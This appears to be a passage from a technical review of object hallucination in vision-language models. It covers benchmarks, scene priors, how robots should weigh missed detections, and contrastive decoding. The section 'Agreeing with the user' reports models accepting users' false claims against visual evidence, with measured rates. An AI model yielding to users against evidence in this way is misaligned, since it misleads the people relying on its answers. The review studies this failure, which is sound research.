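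| Adding a misleading claim to the question | More errors, even on large and clear targets | More errors, mainly on targets that are hard to see | Little change, unless the claim fits the competing object |
| Adding a second image | Little change, if it shows the same kind of scene | Fewer errors, if it shows the target more clearly | More errors, if it contains details like the target's |

Cropping should help under all three explanations, so a successful crop doesn't show which is right. A more informative test would enlarge the target while keeping the rest of the scene. Ge and colleagues came close by giving the model an enlarged crop along with the whole picture, but the crop also showed the model where to look.

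### DO-Bench

*DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) is the most direct attempt to separate contextual priors from weak evidence. Its questions cover two objects in each of 124 scenes. The A-object is present but unusual for the scene. The B-object would be expected there but has been edited out. The image generator GPT-image-1.5 made and edited the scenes, placing each A-object off-centre among other objects. Five annotators checked every image.

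Each scene has ten tests. Eight use the full image, with four strengths of wording for each object. At level 0 the question is neutral. At levels 1 to 3 it follows a false claim by the user, who "suspects", "believes" or "is certain" that the A-object is not in the image. For the B-object, the user presumably claims that it is in the image, though Wang and colleagues print only the wording for present objects. The last two tests ask the neutral question about the A-object in closer views. The cluster view shows the object and its immediate neighbours, and the crop view shows little besides the object.

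Two scores summarise the results:

PerceptionAbility = 100 − ½ × (FN_cluster + FN_crop)

PriorRobust = 100 × [1 − ½ × (A_AUC + B_AUC)]

FN_cluster and FN_crop are the percentages of false denials in the two closer views. A_AUC is the area under the curve of false denial rates from level 0 to level 3, as a share of the largest possible area. If r₀ to r₃ are those rates as fractions, then

A_AUC = (r₀/2 + r₁ + r₂ + r₃/2) / 3

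B_AUC is the same quantity for false affirmations of the B-object.

A model that always answers yes would have a PerceptionAbility of 100 and a PriorRobust of 50, because it never denies the A-object and always affirms the B-object. A model that always answers no would score 0 and 50. If a model were right whenever the question is neutral but otherwise agreed with the user, both areas would be (0 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.83, and its PriorRobust would be about 17. A PriorRobust well below 50 is therefore a sign that a model follows the user's false claims.

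The table gives the main results as percentages. The false denial rate covers all six tests of the A-object. The false affirmation rates follow from the published precision, recall and yes rate.

| Model | Accuracy | False denials | False affirmations | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.7 | 62.5 | 62 | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 33.5 | 57.4 | 80 | 78.3 | 14.0 |
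| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.1 | 55.8 | 6 | 89.1 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.8 | 55.5 | 2 | 81.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 74.4 | 39.5 | 2 | 83.9 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.3 | 39.9 | 3 | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 19.5 | 4 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 18.0 | 8 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5 | 7.5 | 19 | 92.7 | 91.5 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to 62% of the questions about absent objects and 37.5% of those about present ones. Guessing would have given equal rates, so the model was mostly agreeing with the user. The Qwen2.5-VL models almost never affirmed an absent object but answered no to many questions about present ones. Gemini 3 Flash had the best overall scores, yet by these figures it affirmed absent objects more often than GPT-5.2 or Claude did. The accuracies are not exactly comparable, because the correct answer is yes for 60% of the questions by design,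 but the published scores of the three commercial models and Qwen2.5-VL-72B imply a share of two thirds.

Wang and colleagues treat PerceptionAbility as a measure of how many objects a model recovers in a close view. But the formula doesn't subtract the errors in the full view, so the score can't show whether cropping helped. They also say that larger models recover more, but Qwen2.5-VL's score falls from 89.1 at 3 billion parameters to 81.1 at 72 billion. Even with a close view and a neutral question, GPT-5.2 missed one object in eight. Some of the generated objects may not look much like what their names suggest.

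Another experiment tested four InternVL2.5 models on every combination of wording and view. At every strength of wording, false denials were less common with the cluster than with the full image, and least common with the crop. Stronger wording made them more common in every view. The wording therefore affected answers even about large, clear objects, as the contextual-prior explanation predicts. Closer views reduced false denials even when the user was "certain". This fits the weak-evidence explanation, but it also fits the contextual-prior explanation, because the crop removes the scene that makes the object unexpected.

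Two checks reduce the concern that the synthetic images caused the errors. Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between visible traces of editing and false affirmations in ten open models. They also repeated the tests on 50 real photographs and report the same trends. Neither check rules out that subtler oddities in the generated scenes, such as furniture that doesn't belong together, contributed to the errors.

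### Agreeing with the user

DO-Bench uses "prior" to mean a claim by the user rather than an expectation that comes from the scene. If a user says "I am certain there is no chair", a model may agree whatever the room looks like. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user against the evidence "sycophancy".

Models' responses to such claims don't always follow DO-Bench's scale of certainty. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and pictures that invite stereotypes. Questions that a model answered correctly were asked again with a user pressing for a wrong answer. When the user plainly stated the wrong answer, GPT-5.4 Mini accepted it in 78.9% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 60.4% and Gemini 3 Flash in 30.8%. When the user expressed strong conviction instead, the rates fell to 17.9%,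 14.4% and 9.7%. Wang and colleagues confirmed the order of DO-Bench's wordings with human judges and a language classifier, but those checks measured how strong a claim sounds rather than how much it sways a model. Islam and colleagues didn't ask about the presence of objects, so DO-Bench's order may still hold for its own questions, as it did for the InternVL2.5 models.

A false claim may also change how much visual evidence the model uses. *Uncertainty, Not Concealment* (2026) reports that when a text contradicted a chest X-ray, InternVL2-8B attended less to the image and followed the text. If other models do the same, stronger wording also weakens the visual evidence it competes with, so DO-Bench can't vary one while holding the other constant. This is only a possibility, because the finding is a correlation in a single model.

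Users can also imply a claim without stating it. In *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, April 2026), one question asks what logo appears on the batter's baseball cap, although there is no cap in the picture. To find absent objects that fit a scene, the researchers used pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here P(a) is the share of images that contain object a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. If 20% of images contain a chair, 10% a table and 8% both, the two occur together four times as often as they would by chance, and the PMI is log 4. For each object absent from the picture, the researchers added up its positive PMI values with the objects present, then chose the one with the highest total.

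They then asked five open models about a present object, a random absent object and the absent object that the scene suggests, followed by the question that takes this last object for granted. The error rates on the 3,000 images whose objects came from COCO's own labels were:

| Model | False denials | False affirmations, random object | False affirmations, suggested object | Accepted an object the question took for granted |
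|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.4% | 5.9% | 35.1% | 58.4% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.5% | 14.4% | 38.8% | 70.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 7.5% | 2.1% | 13.2% | 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.0% | 2.8% | 18.5% | 35.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5.2% | 8.9% | 45.4% | 93.7% |

Khayatan and colleagues conclude that the models' vision is good enough and that expectations and wording cause most of the hallucinations. The low rate of false denials only weakly supports the claim about vision, because the present object in each picture was the one most closely associated with the suggested absent object. A model could therefore confirm the present object from the scene alone, as with a bat in a baseball scene. ORIC, whose present objects do not fit their scenes, found far more false denials. Qwen2-VL-7B also helped label the images it was then tested on, which may have inflated its results.

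The last column mixes the effect of the question's wording with the effect of the scene, because every question that assumed an object was present asked about one that fitted the scene. A question about an absent object that didn't fit, such as one about the logo on a statue's hat, would have shown the effect of the wording alone.

### Expectation from the scene

A cleaner measure of scene expectation comes from *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, October 2026). Like the makers of BEAF, the researchers erased an object from a photograph and asked whether it was there, but they also asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited photograph. The difference is the model's reliance on the scene:

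reliance = P(yes to the erased object) − P(yes to the unrelated object)

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.40 for an erased keyboard and 0.05 for a giraffe, its reliance is 0.35. The subtraction removes any general tendency to answer yes, along with most side effects of the editing.

Across 30 open models, the average reliance was 0.274. Some of this came from incomplete erasure, since an object detector could still find the erased object in 20 of the 100 photographs. Without those 20, the average was 0.228, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The scene alone therefore made these models about 23 percentage points more likely to affirm an absent object.

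Reliance also predicted errors on unedited photographs. Across 18 models, its rank correlation with the hallucination rate on COCO was 0.78, and 0.77 after Mohammad and Younis controlled for each model's tendency to say yes. On DASH-B, a collection of web images that other researchers chose because they make models hallucinate, the tendency to say yes predicted errors better than reliance did (0.70 against 0.59).

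The study also measured reliance on text by pasting into the picture a sentence that denied a visible object was there. Models that relied heavily on the scene didn't tend to rely heavily on text. The rank correlation was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.76 to 0.20), so with only 18 models the true relation could be moderately negative or close to zero. Text in the picture and a claim in the prompt can also affect models differently. In an example from a bird-recognition test, misleading text in the image changed the answer of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, while a misleading hint in the prompt changed that of LLaVA-1.5-7B. "Contextual prior" thus seems to cover several separate weaknesses, and DO-Bench's PriorRobust mostly measures deference to the prompt.

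Mohammad and Younis use reliance to choose a model for a particular job:

predicted error = error on ordinary questions + reliance × share of misleading questions

Suppose model A has an ordinary error of 5% and a reliance of 0.40, and model B has 10% and 0.10. If the scene misleads on a tenth of the questions, the predicted errors are 9% for A and 11% for B. If it misleads on half of them, they are 25% and 15%. B is the better choice when the scene misleads on more than a sixth of the questions. With several cues, such as scene and text, the formula adds a term for each. The researchers calibrate an automatic detector on 650 to 1,200 labelled examples, then use it to estimate the share of misleading questions from the new images.

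The method changed the choice of model on 29 of 87 test sets, and the new choice made fewer errors on 27 of them. In a preregistered test on new images, with 80% misleading questions, it reduced the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8% on two datasets. On COCO it made no real difference (6.6% and 6.4%), because nearly every model already answered most of the misleading questions correctly. An expectation from the scene is evidently not enough to cause an error when the visual evidence is strong.

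Questions about an absent object that the scene suggests are also rare in some settings. They made up only 6.7% of the questions about COCO objects that people wrote while looking at photographs. They are likely to be much more common when a robot checks whether a chair is still in its office.

Replacing the image with a blank one tests a narrower idea, that the bias comes from the wording of the question. In *When Visual Signals Mislead*, Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026) asked three models about attributes, such as whether a jacket was leather, and repeated each question with a plain grey image. A model's preference for "yes" with the grey image hardly predicted which false attributes it accepted (rank correlations of 0.07 to 0.18). Its preference with the real image predicted them much better, but this is almost inevitable because that preference determines the answer. The grey image removes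 the scene as well as the target, so the result counts against a bias from the wording but not against one from expectations based on the scene.

### Evidence from the wrong object

*EAZY* (Che, Liu and colleagues, March 2025) looks for the cause of hallucinations in the picture itself. The researchers recorded which visual tokens LLaVA-1.5 gave the most attention (the weight that sets how much each token contributes) while it named an object. In the middle layers, attention was mostly on the object if it was real, and often on something similar if it was invented. When the model named a television that wasn't there, its attention was on a microwave. For an invented laptop it was on a black notebook, and for invented apples it was on a papaya and some kiwis.

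Che and colleagues then replaced the most attended tokens with zeros and asked the model for a new description. On 200 COCO photographs that reliably made the model hallucinate, zeroing five of the 576 tokens for each invented object removed 74% of those objects. Zeroing eight removed about 80% of the invented objects and about 10% of the real ones. In the fruit picture, the model stopped reporting apples and oranges and correctly mentioned kiwis.

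These results show that most of the invented objects depended on a small part of the picture, but that part didn't always resemble the object. One invented baseball glove depended on a baseball, which suggests a glove but doesn't look like one. Erasing the ball's tokens would remove the glove whether the model had mistaken the ball for a glove or added a glove because the two often appear together. Che and colleagues also tried other replacements, but only for the most attended tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how many invented objects would disappear after changes elsewhere in the picture.

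The study's best-known figure, that visual bias caused 80% of the changes in hallucination, comes from a different experiment. Che and colleagues added so much noise to the same 200 photographs that little of the content remained. Of the 284 invented objects, 20% still appeared in the new descriptions. The researchers attributed the other 80% to visual bias, which they define as including ambiguous images and a poor match between visual features and words. Zeroing tokens in the original pictures failed to remove 43% of the objects that remained despite the noise. The researchers attributed these objects, 8.6% of the 284, mainly to a language prior, and the remaining 11.4% to other causes.

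The 80% is therefore the share of invented objects that disappeared from the descriptions when noise hid the picture. Noise also made the descriptions shorter, which alone would reduce the number of invented objects. And if a fork had led the model to expect a knife, hiding the fork would remove the knife, and the method would count a contextual prior as visual bias. The noisy pictures also produced new invented objects, which soon outnumbered the surviving ones. Che and colleagues see this as further evidence of visual bias, but a model that invents objects when there is almost nothing left to misread could equally be relying on its expectations. The 80% figure does show that most of the original hallucinations did not come from language alone, but it is weak evidence about other images or models, because the photographs came from a set on which one older model always failed.

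MVH-Bench provides better evidence for the wrong-object explanation, because false descriptions misled models less when they matched nothing in the images.

### How much evidence arrives

Weak evidence seems a poor explanation for many false affirmations. *NoLan* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder could detect with high accuracy whether an object was present in the POPE cases where the full model hallucinated. The model could still lose that information after the encoder, although V2R-Bench's evidence for a loss at the projector is doubtful. Weak evidence seems a better explanation for false denials of small objects. In *Watch Closely* (2025), shrinking a car in a picture while keeping a person the same size changed the model's output scores. The paper also argues that the causes are often entangled, because misreading one object early in a description can lead the model to invent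 others.

The weak-evidence argument assumes that a model without evidence will answer anyway, but models differ in how often they do. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, replaced the images for 1,000 questions, 350 of them from POPE, with black rectangles. Qwen3-VL models refused to answer or pointed out the missing image in 93–98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B gave an ordinary answer in 72%. In 28.1% of cases across nine models, the black image clearly changed the model's internal scores, but the model still made up an answer. A black rectangle is much easier to notice than a dark corner that may or may not contain a chair, so the Qwen3-VL result doesn't show that these models would express uncertainty about whether the chair is there.

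### Which explanation fits which change

The weak-evidence explanation fits darkness best, since the errors on DarkQA's darkest images were mainly false denials. The wrong-object explanation fits glare and reflections better, because they can look like objects.

Weak evidence is also consistent with errors on small targets, because enlarging the targets corrected many errors even when the image gained no detail. Errors after a change of viewpoint have two possible explanations. If the camera has moved behind a chair, the details that identify the chair may be hidden, so the evidence is weak even in a bright image. If the model receives several views and the details are visible, it may take them from the wrong view. Errors on in-class negatives also suggest that the model uses evidence from the wrong object, since the image contains a real chair.

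Errors in unexpected surroundings are the best evidence for a contextual prior, especially when the model reports an absent object that would fit the scene. Errors in cluttered scenes without a mismatch are harder to attribute to one explanation. A chair among desks and boxes may be too small for the model to represent well, but the model could also be drawing on the desks and boxes instead of the chair.

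The experiments so far can't distinguish between the explanations when a target is both hard to see and unexpected, like a dim train in an office and probably many of DO-Bench's off-centre A-objects. Cropping can't distinguish between them either, because it enlarges the target and removes the scene at the same time. Neither DO-Bench nor EAZY adds a second image, which would be the best test for a mix-up between objects.

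A better experiment would place the same chair, at the same size, in an office and beside a swimming pool, and photograph both scenes in good and poor light. If the model missed the chair more often by the pool than in the office, even in good light, expectation would be overriding clear evidence. If the difference appeared only in poor light, expectation would be filling a gap left by weak evidence. Adding a second, different chair to half of the pictures would show how often the model looked at the wrong one.

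## What a missed detection says about whether an object is there

A robot that photographed the blue office chair yesterday returns to the same spot today, and its model does not report the chair. Someone may have taken the chair away, or the model may have made a false denial. In this section, a miss is any look in which the model fails to report the target, whether or not the target is there. How far a miss should lower the robot's belief depends on two probabilities:

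likelihood ratio = P(miss if the chair is present) / P(miss if the chair is absent)

odds after the miss = odds before the miss × likelihood ratio

If the ratio is 1, the miss is no evidence that the chair is gone, and if it is close to 0, the chair is almost certainly gone. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is strictly true only when the ratio is 1. Whenever a detection makes the chair's presence more likely, a miss must make it less likely, though the effect may be very small, because each look ends in one or the other.

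### Weak and strong misses

In the Spot robot trial by Shrote and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B missed two thirds of the visible chairs but none of the cones. It missed the red stool in 10 of 16 images and the person in 1 of 16. Difficult views don't fully explain the misses, since the model missed 28.6% of the targets in clear view, compared with 42.9% of those partly hidden.

Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the chair is where it last saw it, or odds of 19 to 1. The model never reported an object that was absent, so if the chair is gone, the chance that the model reports no chair is close to 1. The likelihood ratio is then about 2/3, and one miss lowers the odds to 12.7 to 1, or 93%. For a target that the model misses as rarely as it missed the person, the ratio would be 1/16, and one miss would lower a 95% belief to 54%.

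A detection of the chair is much stronger evidence than a miss. There were no false detections in 193 images without a visible target, so the true false-detection rate could be as high as about 1.5%. Even at that rate, a detection is at least 20 times as likely when the chair is present as when it is absent. The true ratio may be lower, because the robot's four cameras faced different ways and many of the 193 images probably showed nothing like the target.

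The wording of the question also changes the ratio. When Shrote and colleagues reran the same images with a simple paraphrase, none of the answers about visible targets changed. Broader descriptions, such as "find the chair", recovered 11 of the 21 misses, but one image with a different chair then counted as a detection. The broader question only requires the model to recognize the type of object, not the specific one. A miss is then stronger evidence that there is no chair at all, but a detection is weaker evidence that the blue chair is there.

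Some robot systems have the opposite problem and almost never report that an object is absent. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (Paul, Butani and Martinson, 2026) tested systems that search a robot's stored images for an object, using 800 queries about eight apartments. When a language model decided from captions or other text alone, it correctly reported at most 9% of the absent objects as absent. Checking the five most promising images with SAM3, a detector that accepts text queries, raised this to as much as 92.5%.

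Even that system's "not found" is only moderate evidence that an object is absent. The system failed to find the right image for 36.2% of the objects that were present, mostly because it answered "not found". The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 0.362 / 0.925, or about 0.39. If nearly all of those failures were "not found" answers, a "not found" would lower a 95% belief that the object is there only to about 88%.

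### Six looks from the same place

A robot's second look adds little evidence if it fails for the same reason as the first. Shrote and colleagues chose eight viewpoints from which a person could see the target: three for the chair, three for the stool and two for the cone. The robot left each viewpoint and came back six times, to within 15 cm and 7.5° of its earlier position.

In 36 of 40 pairs of consecutive looks (90%), the second look had the same outcome as the first. The model missed the object again after 87.0% of misses, but missed it after only 5.9% of detections. If the looks had been independent, with the same overall miss rate of 54.2%, about half of the pairs would have matched. At each of the three chair viewpoints, the model missed the chair in all six looks.

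These figures don't show that one miss causes the next. Shrote and colleagues acknowledge that each viewpoint may simply have its own miss rate, close to 0 at some and close to 1 at others. Either way, it is wrong to multiply the odds by 2/3 for every miss.

For six independent misses, the calculation is

19 × (2/3)⁶ = 1.67

which is a belief of about 63%. Now suppose the model always misses the chair from two thirds of viewpoints and always detects it from the rest. The first miss still has a ratio of 2/3. But if the chair is present, that miss also shows that the robot is at one of the bad viewpoints, where five more misses are certain. They have a ratio of 1, so six misses count as one and the belief stays at about 93%. If the robot already knew that the model always misses the chair from this spot, even the first miss would tell it nothing, and the belief would remain at 95%.

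Roboticists recognised this problem before VLMs. Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014) point out in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* that a stationary robot looking at an unchanging scene learns almost nothing new after a handful of images. Two looks are independent only after accounting for everything else that affects detection, such as the lighting and the surroundings. Their robot therefore learned how strongly its detector's outputs at different positions were correlated, and weighed the information from a new viewpoint against the effort of driving there.

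Ecologists have the same difficulty with rare animals. *Using historical dip net data to infer absence of flatwoods salamanders* (Brooks and Haas, 2021) studied ponds in Florida where the chance of finding larvae in one survey of an occupied pond ranged from 2% in the worst year to 88% in the best. Ten surveys in the worst year would miss the salamanders 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), whereas two in the best year would miss them only 1.4% of the time. At two ponds, surveyors found larvae again after nine years without a detection. Surveying in different years helps because the conditions change. A robot likewise needs to change whatever is causing the misses, which may not be its position.

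Repeated positive answers can also share a cause. In Liu, Quan and colleagues' *RoboFind* (2026), a robot searches for a user's own belongings and stops when its navigation model outputs a stop command three times in a row. In 15 of 20 trials, the first object it stopped at was the wrong one. The navigation model received only a short description, such as "black umbrella", so all three outputs could come from mistaking the same similar object for the target. When a separate vision encoder compared each candidate with stored pictures of the target, and the robot kept searching after a rejection, the number of trials that ended at a wrong object fell to one.

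### The same answers with the chair removed

Shrote and colleagues then removed the targets and sent the robot back to the same eight viewpoints, six times each. The model correctly reported nothing in all 48 looks. At each of the three chair viewpoints, it had therefore reported nothing six times out of six, both when the chair was in plain view and when it was gone. A rule that uses only these outcomes, and starts from the same belief in both situations, cannot distinguish them.

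Six misses can still be evidence that the target is absent. Across all eight viewpoints, six misses occurred at three when the target was present and at all eight when it was absent, a ratio of 3/8, which would lower a 95% belief that the target is there to about 88%. The ratio is 1 only for the chair, and three out of three is compatible with a true rate of six-miss sequences well below 100%. Shrote and colleagues picked the viewpoints deliberately, so neither ratio is an estimate for viewpoints in general.

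They tried three ways to distinguish a chair that was gone from one the model had failed to detect. The first was to count only misses from viewpoints at least 50 cm or 20° apart. In a replay of the saved observations, this correctly rejected all 48 memories of removed targets, but also 18 of the 48 memories of targets that were still there. All 18 were of the chair, so changing the viewpoint was not enough to make the model detect it reliably.

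The second was to reword the question while asking for the same particular object, which recovered none of the 18. The third was the comparison with a stored picture of the target. The model had rejected all 12 pairs that showed the target and all 12 in which the target had been removed, so its answers had a likelihood ratio of 1.

However, all of these comparisons use the final yes or no, and a "yes" below the robot's confidence threshold counted as a miss, just like a firm "no". If the model's confidence was usually higher with the chair present, the raw outputs could have distinguished the two conditions even though the final answers did not. Shrote and colleagues limit their claim to the system they used and accept that better perception or other sensors could resolve the ambiguity.

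### Rules that assume a miss rate

Many robots keep a running probability that an object is still in its place. One common method is the persistence filter, which *Perpetua* (2025) describes using the probability of missing an object that is present and the probability of detecting one that is absent. Canh, Zhang and Chong (2026), in *Which Objects Stay?*, set these to 0.2 and 0.001 for every object. Their filter learns how often each object moves but not how often the detector misses it, so a chair that is hard to detect could look like one that people often move. They chose these values for simulated data with perfect segmentation and tracking, where a miss rate of 0.2 may be reasonable, but it is far below the two thirds measured for the chair.

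*Language-Conditioned Observation Models for Visual Object Search* (Nguyen, Hrosinkov and colleagues, 2023) assumes a detection rate of 0.7 when the detector's confidence is high and 0.5 when it is low. *PBD-AG* (Bao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counts a miss only if the object should have been visible, meaning that it was within the camera's view and nothing blocked it. Each counted miss roughly halves the odds that the object is there, by subtracting 0.70 from the logarithm of the odds.

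The table applies these assumptions to six misses, starting from a belief of 95% and ignoring the time between visits. The second row uses the result Shrote and colleagues report for their adapted version of the rule.

| How the robot treats each miss | Likelihood ratio per miss | Belief after six misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rates of Canh and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.1% |
| Adapted rule of Nguyen, Hrosinkov and colleagues | 0.34 | 2.9% |
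| Rule of Bao and colleagues | 0.50 | 22% |
| Chair's measured rate, independent misses | 0.67 | 63% |
| Chair's measured rate, only the first miss counts | 0.67, then 1 | 93% |
| Misses certain from this viewpoint | 1 | 95% |

The chair was in plain view during six misses at each of its viewpoints, so the first two rules would have made the robot almost certain, wrongly, that the chair was absent. Using the measured miss rate helps, but 10 misses in 15 images is a small sample, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 88%. Six independent misses would lower the belief that the chair is there to 6% if the true rate is 38%, but only to 90% if it is 88%.

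The visibility check used by Bao and colleagues can establish that the camera had a clear view, but not that the model could recognise what was in it. In their simulated tests, objects that were present were wrongly counted as absent in 1.4% of checks with the visibility check and 26.2% without it. It would not have helped with the chair, which a person could see in every one of those images.

When Shrote and colleagues adapted this rule to their own data, the result depended on the starting belief. With a starting belief of 90%, the rule rejected all eight memories of removed targets but kept only five of the eight valid ones. At 95%, it kept all the valid memories but rejected none of the memories of removed targets. Bao and colleagues remove an object when the belief falls to 12%, and six misses lower 90% to 11.9% but 95% only to 22%. Two more misses would have taken the 95% case below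 12%. Simply counting misses was no better, because a rule that rejected a memory after six misses still rejected the three valid memories of the chair.

The starting belief should also fall with time. If an object stays in one place for L days on average and is equally likely to move at any moment, the chance that it is still there after t days is e^(−t/L). For a chair with an average stay of 14 days, this is 95% after 17 hours and 61% after a week. Starting from 61%, one effective miss lowers the belief to about 51%, and six independent misses lower it to 12%. Canh and colleagues got much better predictions by estimating an object's stay from the histories of similar-looking objects than by using a hand-written table of average stays.

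### Stopping the visits without declaring the object gone

Shrote and colleagues address this by deciding whether the chair's remembered location is still worth driving to, rather than whether the chair is there. Each memory of a verified object starts as active, so the robot may use its location as a destination. After the first failed visit, the memory becomes suspect and the robot no longer drives straight to that location. A second miss from a clearly different position makes the memory dormant. Repeated misses from almost the same position count only once.

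Whether a memory is suspect or dormant, the robot keeps the old pictures and never records the object as absent. In either state, the robot also avoids going directly to the remembered location and instead explores the edges of the area it has already mapped. A new verified detection makes the memory active again. The original persistence filter, as *Perpetua* notes, instead treats a feature that has vanished as permanently gone.

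It can make sense to stop visiting a place where the chair probably still is. The chance that another visit succeeds is

P(success) = P(chair present) × P(detection if present, given the earlier misses)

With only one effective miss, the first factor (the probability that the chair is still there) is 93%. But across the revisits, a detection followed a miss only 13% of the time, so another look from the same place would succeed about 12% of the time. The robot may do better to search elsewhere, even though it has little reason to think anyone moved the chair.

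This argument is weaker when the robot views the same place from a new viewpoint, because the model might detect the chair from there. The rule removes the whole memory as a destination after one failed visit. At the chair's measured miss rate, that would happen about two thirds of the time even if nobody had moved the chair. Shrote and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can send the robot away from objects that are still there. Xie and colleagues' place-registered verification instead compares the same physical place across visits.

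To test the rule, Shrote and colleagues removed the red stool, let one visit fail, and then started new searches from three positions. A version of the system that forgot earlier failures chose the stool's old location all three times, while the new version always chose unexplored areas. This follows almost directly from the rule, which stops the robot from choosing a suspect memory as its destination. The three searches also shared one failed visit. Each search ended once the robot had chosen where to go, so the test doesn't show whether the new version would have found the stool faster.

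In a separate trial, the researchers put the stool back. The robot set out for a remembered location, while an operator steered it towards the destinations it had chosen. On the way, it detected the stool after 17 observations and nine VLM checks, and stored a new verified memory. The trial shows that the robot can update its memory while moving, but Shrote and colleagues don't regard it as a test of whether dormant memories recover.

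The study used four targets, one indoor workspace and one model with 8 billion parameters, and the researchers set the distance and angle thresholds by hand. Other models may have very different miss rates, and even this one never missed the cone in the first set of images. The search tests covered only a stool that was actually gone. Repeating them with the blue chair still in place would show how much time the robot loses when it abandons a correct memory.

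## Mitigation by changing how the model decodes its answer

When a model misses an object, such as a blue office chair, one remedy is to change how it turns its scores for possible words into an answer. Several methods do this without retraining the model or taking another photograph. Most run the model more than once on the same question and combine the scores. These methods need access to the model's internal values, so researchers have tested them on open models.

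### Subtracting a noised run

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, introduced Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD). It runs the model once on the original image and once on a copy covered in random noise, then combines the scores for each possible answer y:

z_VCD(y) = (1 + α) × z(y | image) − α × z(y | noised image)

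Here z is the score and α sets the strength of the contrast. Leng and colleagues used α = 1, which doubles the original score and subtracts the noised one.

Suppose a picture shows a keyboard but no mouse, and a user asks whether there is a mouse. With the original image, "yes" scores 2.0 and "no" 1.6, so the model gives "yes" a probability of 60%. With the noised copy, the scores are 1.8 and 0.6. VCD then computes

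yes: 2 × 2.0 − 1.8 = 2.2

no: 2 × 1.6 − 0.6 = 2.6

and "no" now has a probability of 60%.

VCD relies on the assumption that noise hides the picture but leaves the model's learned associations in place. When Leng and colleagues added noise to a picture of a black banana, "black" became less likely and "yellow" and "green" more likely. With noised photographs, models also hallucinated more objects that are common in COCO or that usually appear with the objects shown. If the score for "mouse" stays high when the picture is unreadable, that score probably comes from a contextual prior, and VCD subtracts it.

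This works only if the noise removes something. Let g be the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". VCD changes it to

g + α × (g − g_noised)

Suppose the chair is in a room so dark that g is −0.4, and the model wrongly answers no. Adding noise removes little further evidence from such a dark image, so g_noised may also be about −0.4, in which case VCD changes nothing. If g_noised happens to be −0.2, the result is −0.6, and the model becomes more confident in its wrong answer. The same can happen with a badly blurred image. VCD can increase the influence of evidence that the model has underused, but only if the image contains that evidence.

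VCD considers only answers that are at least a tenth as likely as the top answer on the original image, because subtraction could otherwise promote an absurd answer just because it scored very low in the noised run. But this safeguard also means that, when there are only two possible answers, a model that is more than about 91% sure of "no" can't switch to "yes". *Beyond Logits* (2026) reports that contrastive decoding can also produce invalid tokens and abrupt changes of meaning in longer answers.

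Leng and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on POPE images with added noise, and its performance fell as the noise increased, but they used ordinary decoding in that test. They evaluated VCD on the benchmarks' normal images.

### A push towards "yes"

VCD's assumption about the noised run doesn't always hold. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) found that the noised run leans towards "no" on yes/no questions. On POPE's random questions about COCO images, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes 39.2% of the time with the original images and 28.2% with noised ones. This fits the many false denials on DarkQA's darkest images. Subtracting the noised run then pushes the final answer towards "yes".

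The table shows the effect on two sets of POPE questions. The second set uses images from a different collection, GQA. The error rates were calculated from the published accuracies and yes rates.

| Questions and method | Accuracy | False affirmations | False denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random, ordinary decoding | 87.1% | 2% | 24% |
| COCO random, VCD | 88.6% | 8% | 15% |
| GQA adversarial, ordinary decoding | 80.9% | 23% | 15% |
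| GQA adversarial, VCD | 78.0% | 35% | 9% |

VCD reduced false denials and increased false affirmations on both the COCO and GQA questions. Accuracy rose on COCO because the model had been missing many objects, and fell on GQA because the model was already saying yes too often. Yin and colleagues got gains comparable to contrastive decoding's by adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, or by changing close decisions to "yes".

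Yin and colleagues also question the use of random sampling as the baseline in many studies. A model that samples from its answer probabilities sometimes gives an answer to which it assigned a low probability. In one example, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave "yes" a probability of 8.8% and "no" 91.2% when asked about an absent cell phone, so sampling would produce the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. VCD's safeguard removes "yes" because its probability is less than a tenth of that of "no". Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely answer, prevents the same error without a second run of the model. Yin and colleagues found that the safeguard alone accounted for nearly all of the gains under sampling.

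Their conclusion that these gains have nothing to do with reducing hallucination seems right for much of VCD's results, but too strong for contrastive decoding in general. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the subtraction more directly in *CONCOR*. They gave models 2,000 COCO images, each with five possible objects, and measured, before applying any safeguard, whether the contrast raised the score of the object in the picture relative to the absent ones. No answer was a yes or no, so a general push towards "yes" could not help.

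They compared VCD with three methods that use a different contrast run. Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, such as telling the model that it is a confused object detector. Self-Introspective Decoding (SID) keeps only a few image tokens that receive little attention. AvisC keeps image tokens that receive a lot of attention but have little to do with the question. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with one correct object per question. Without any of these methods, the model's accuracy was 71.1%.

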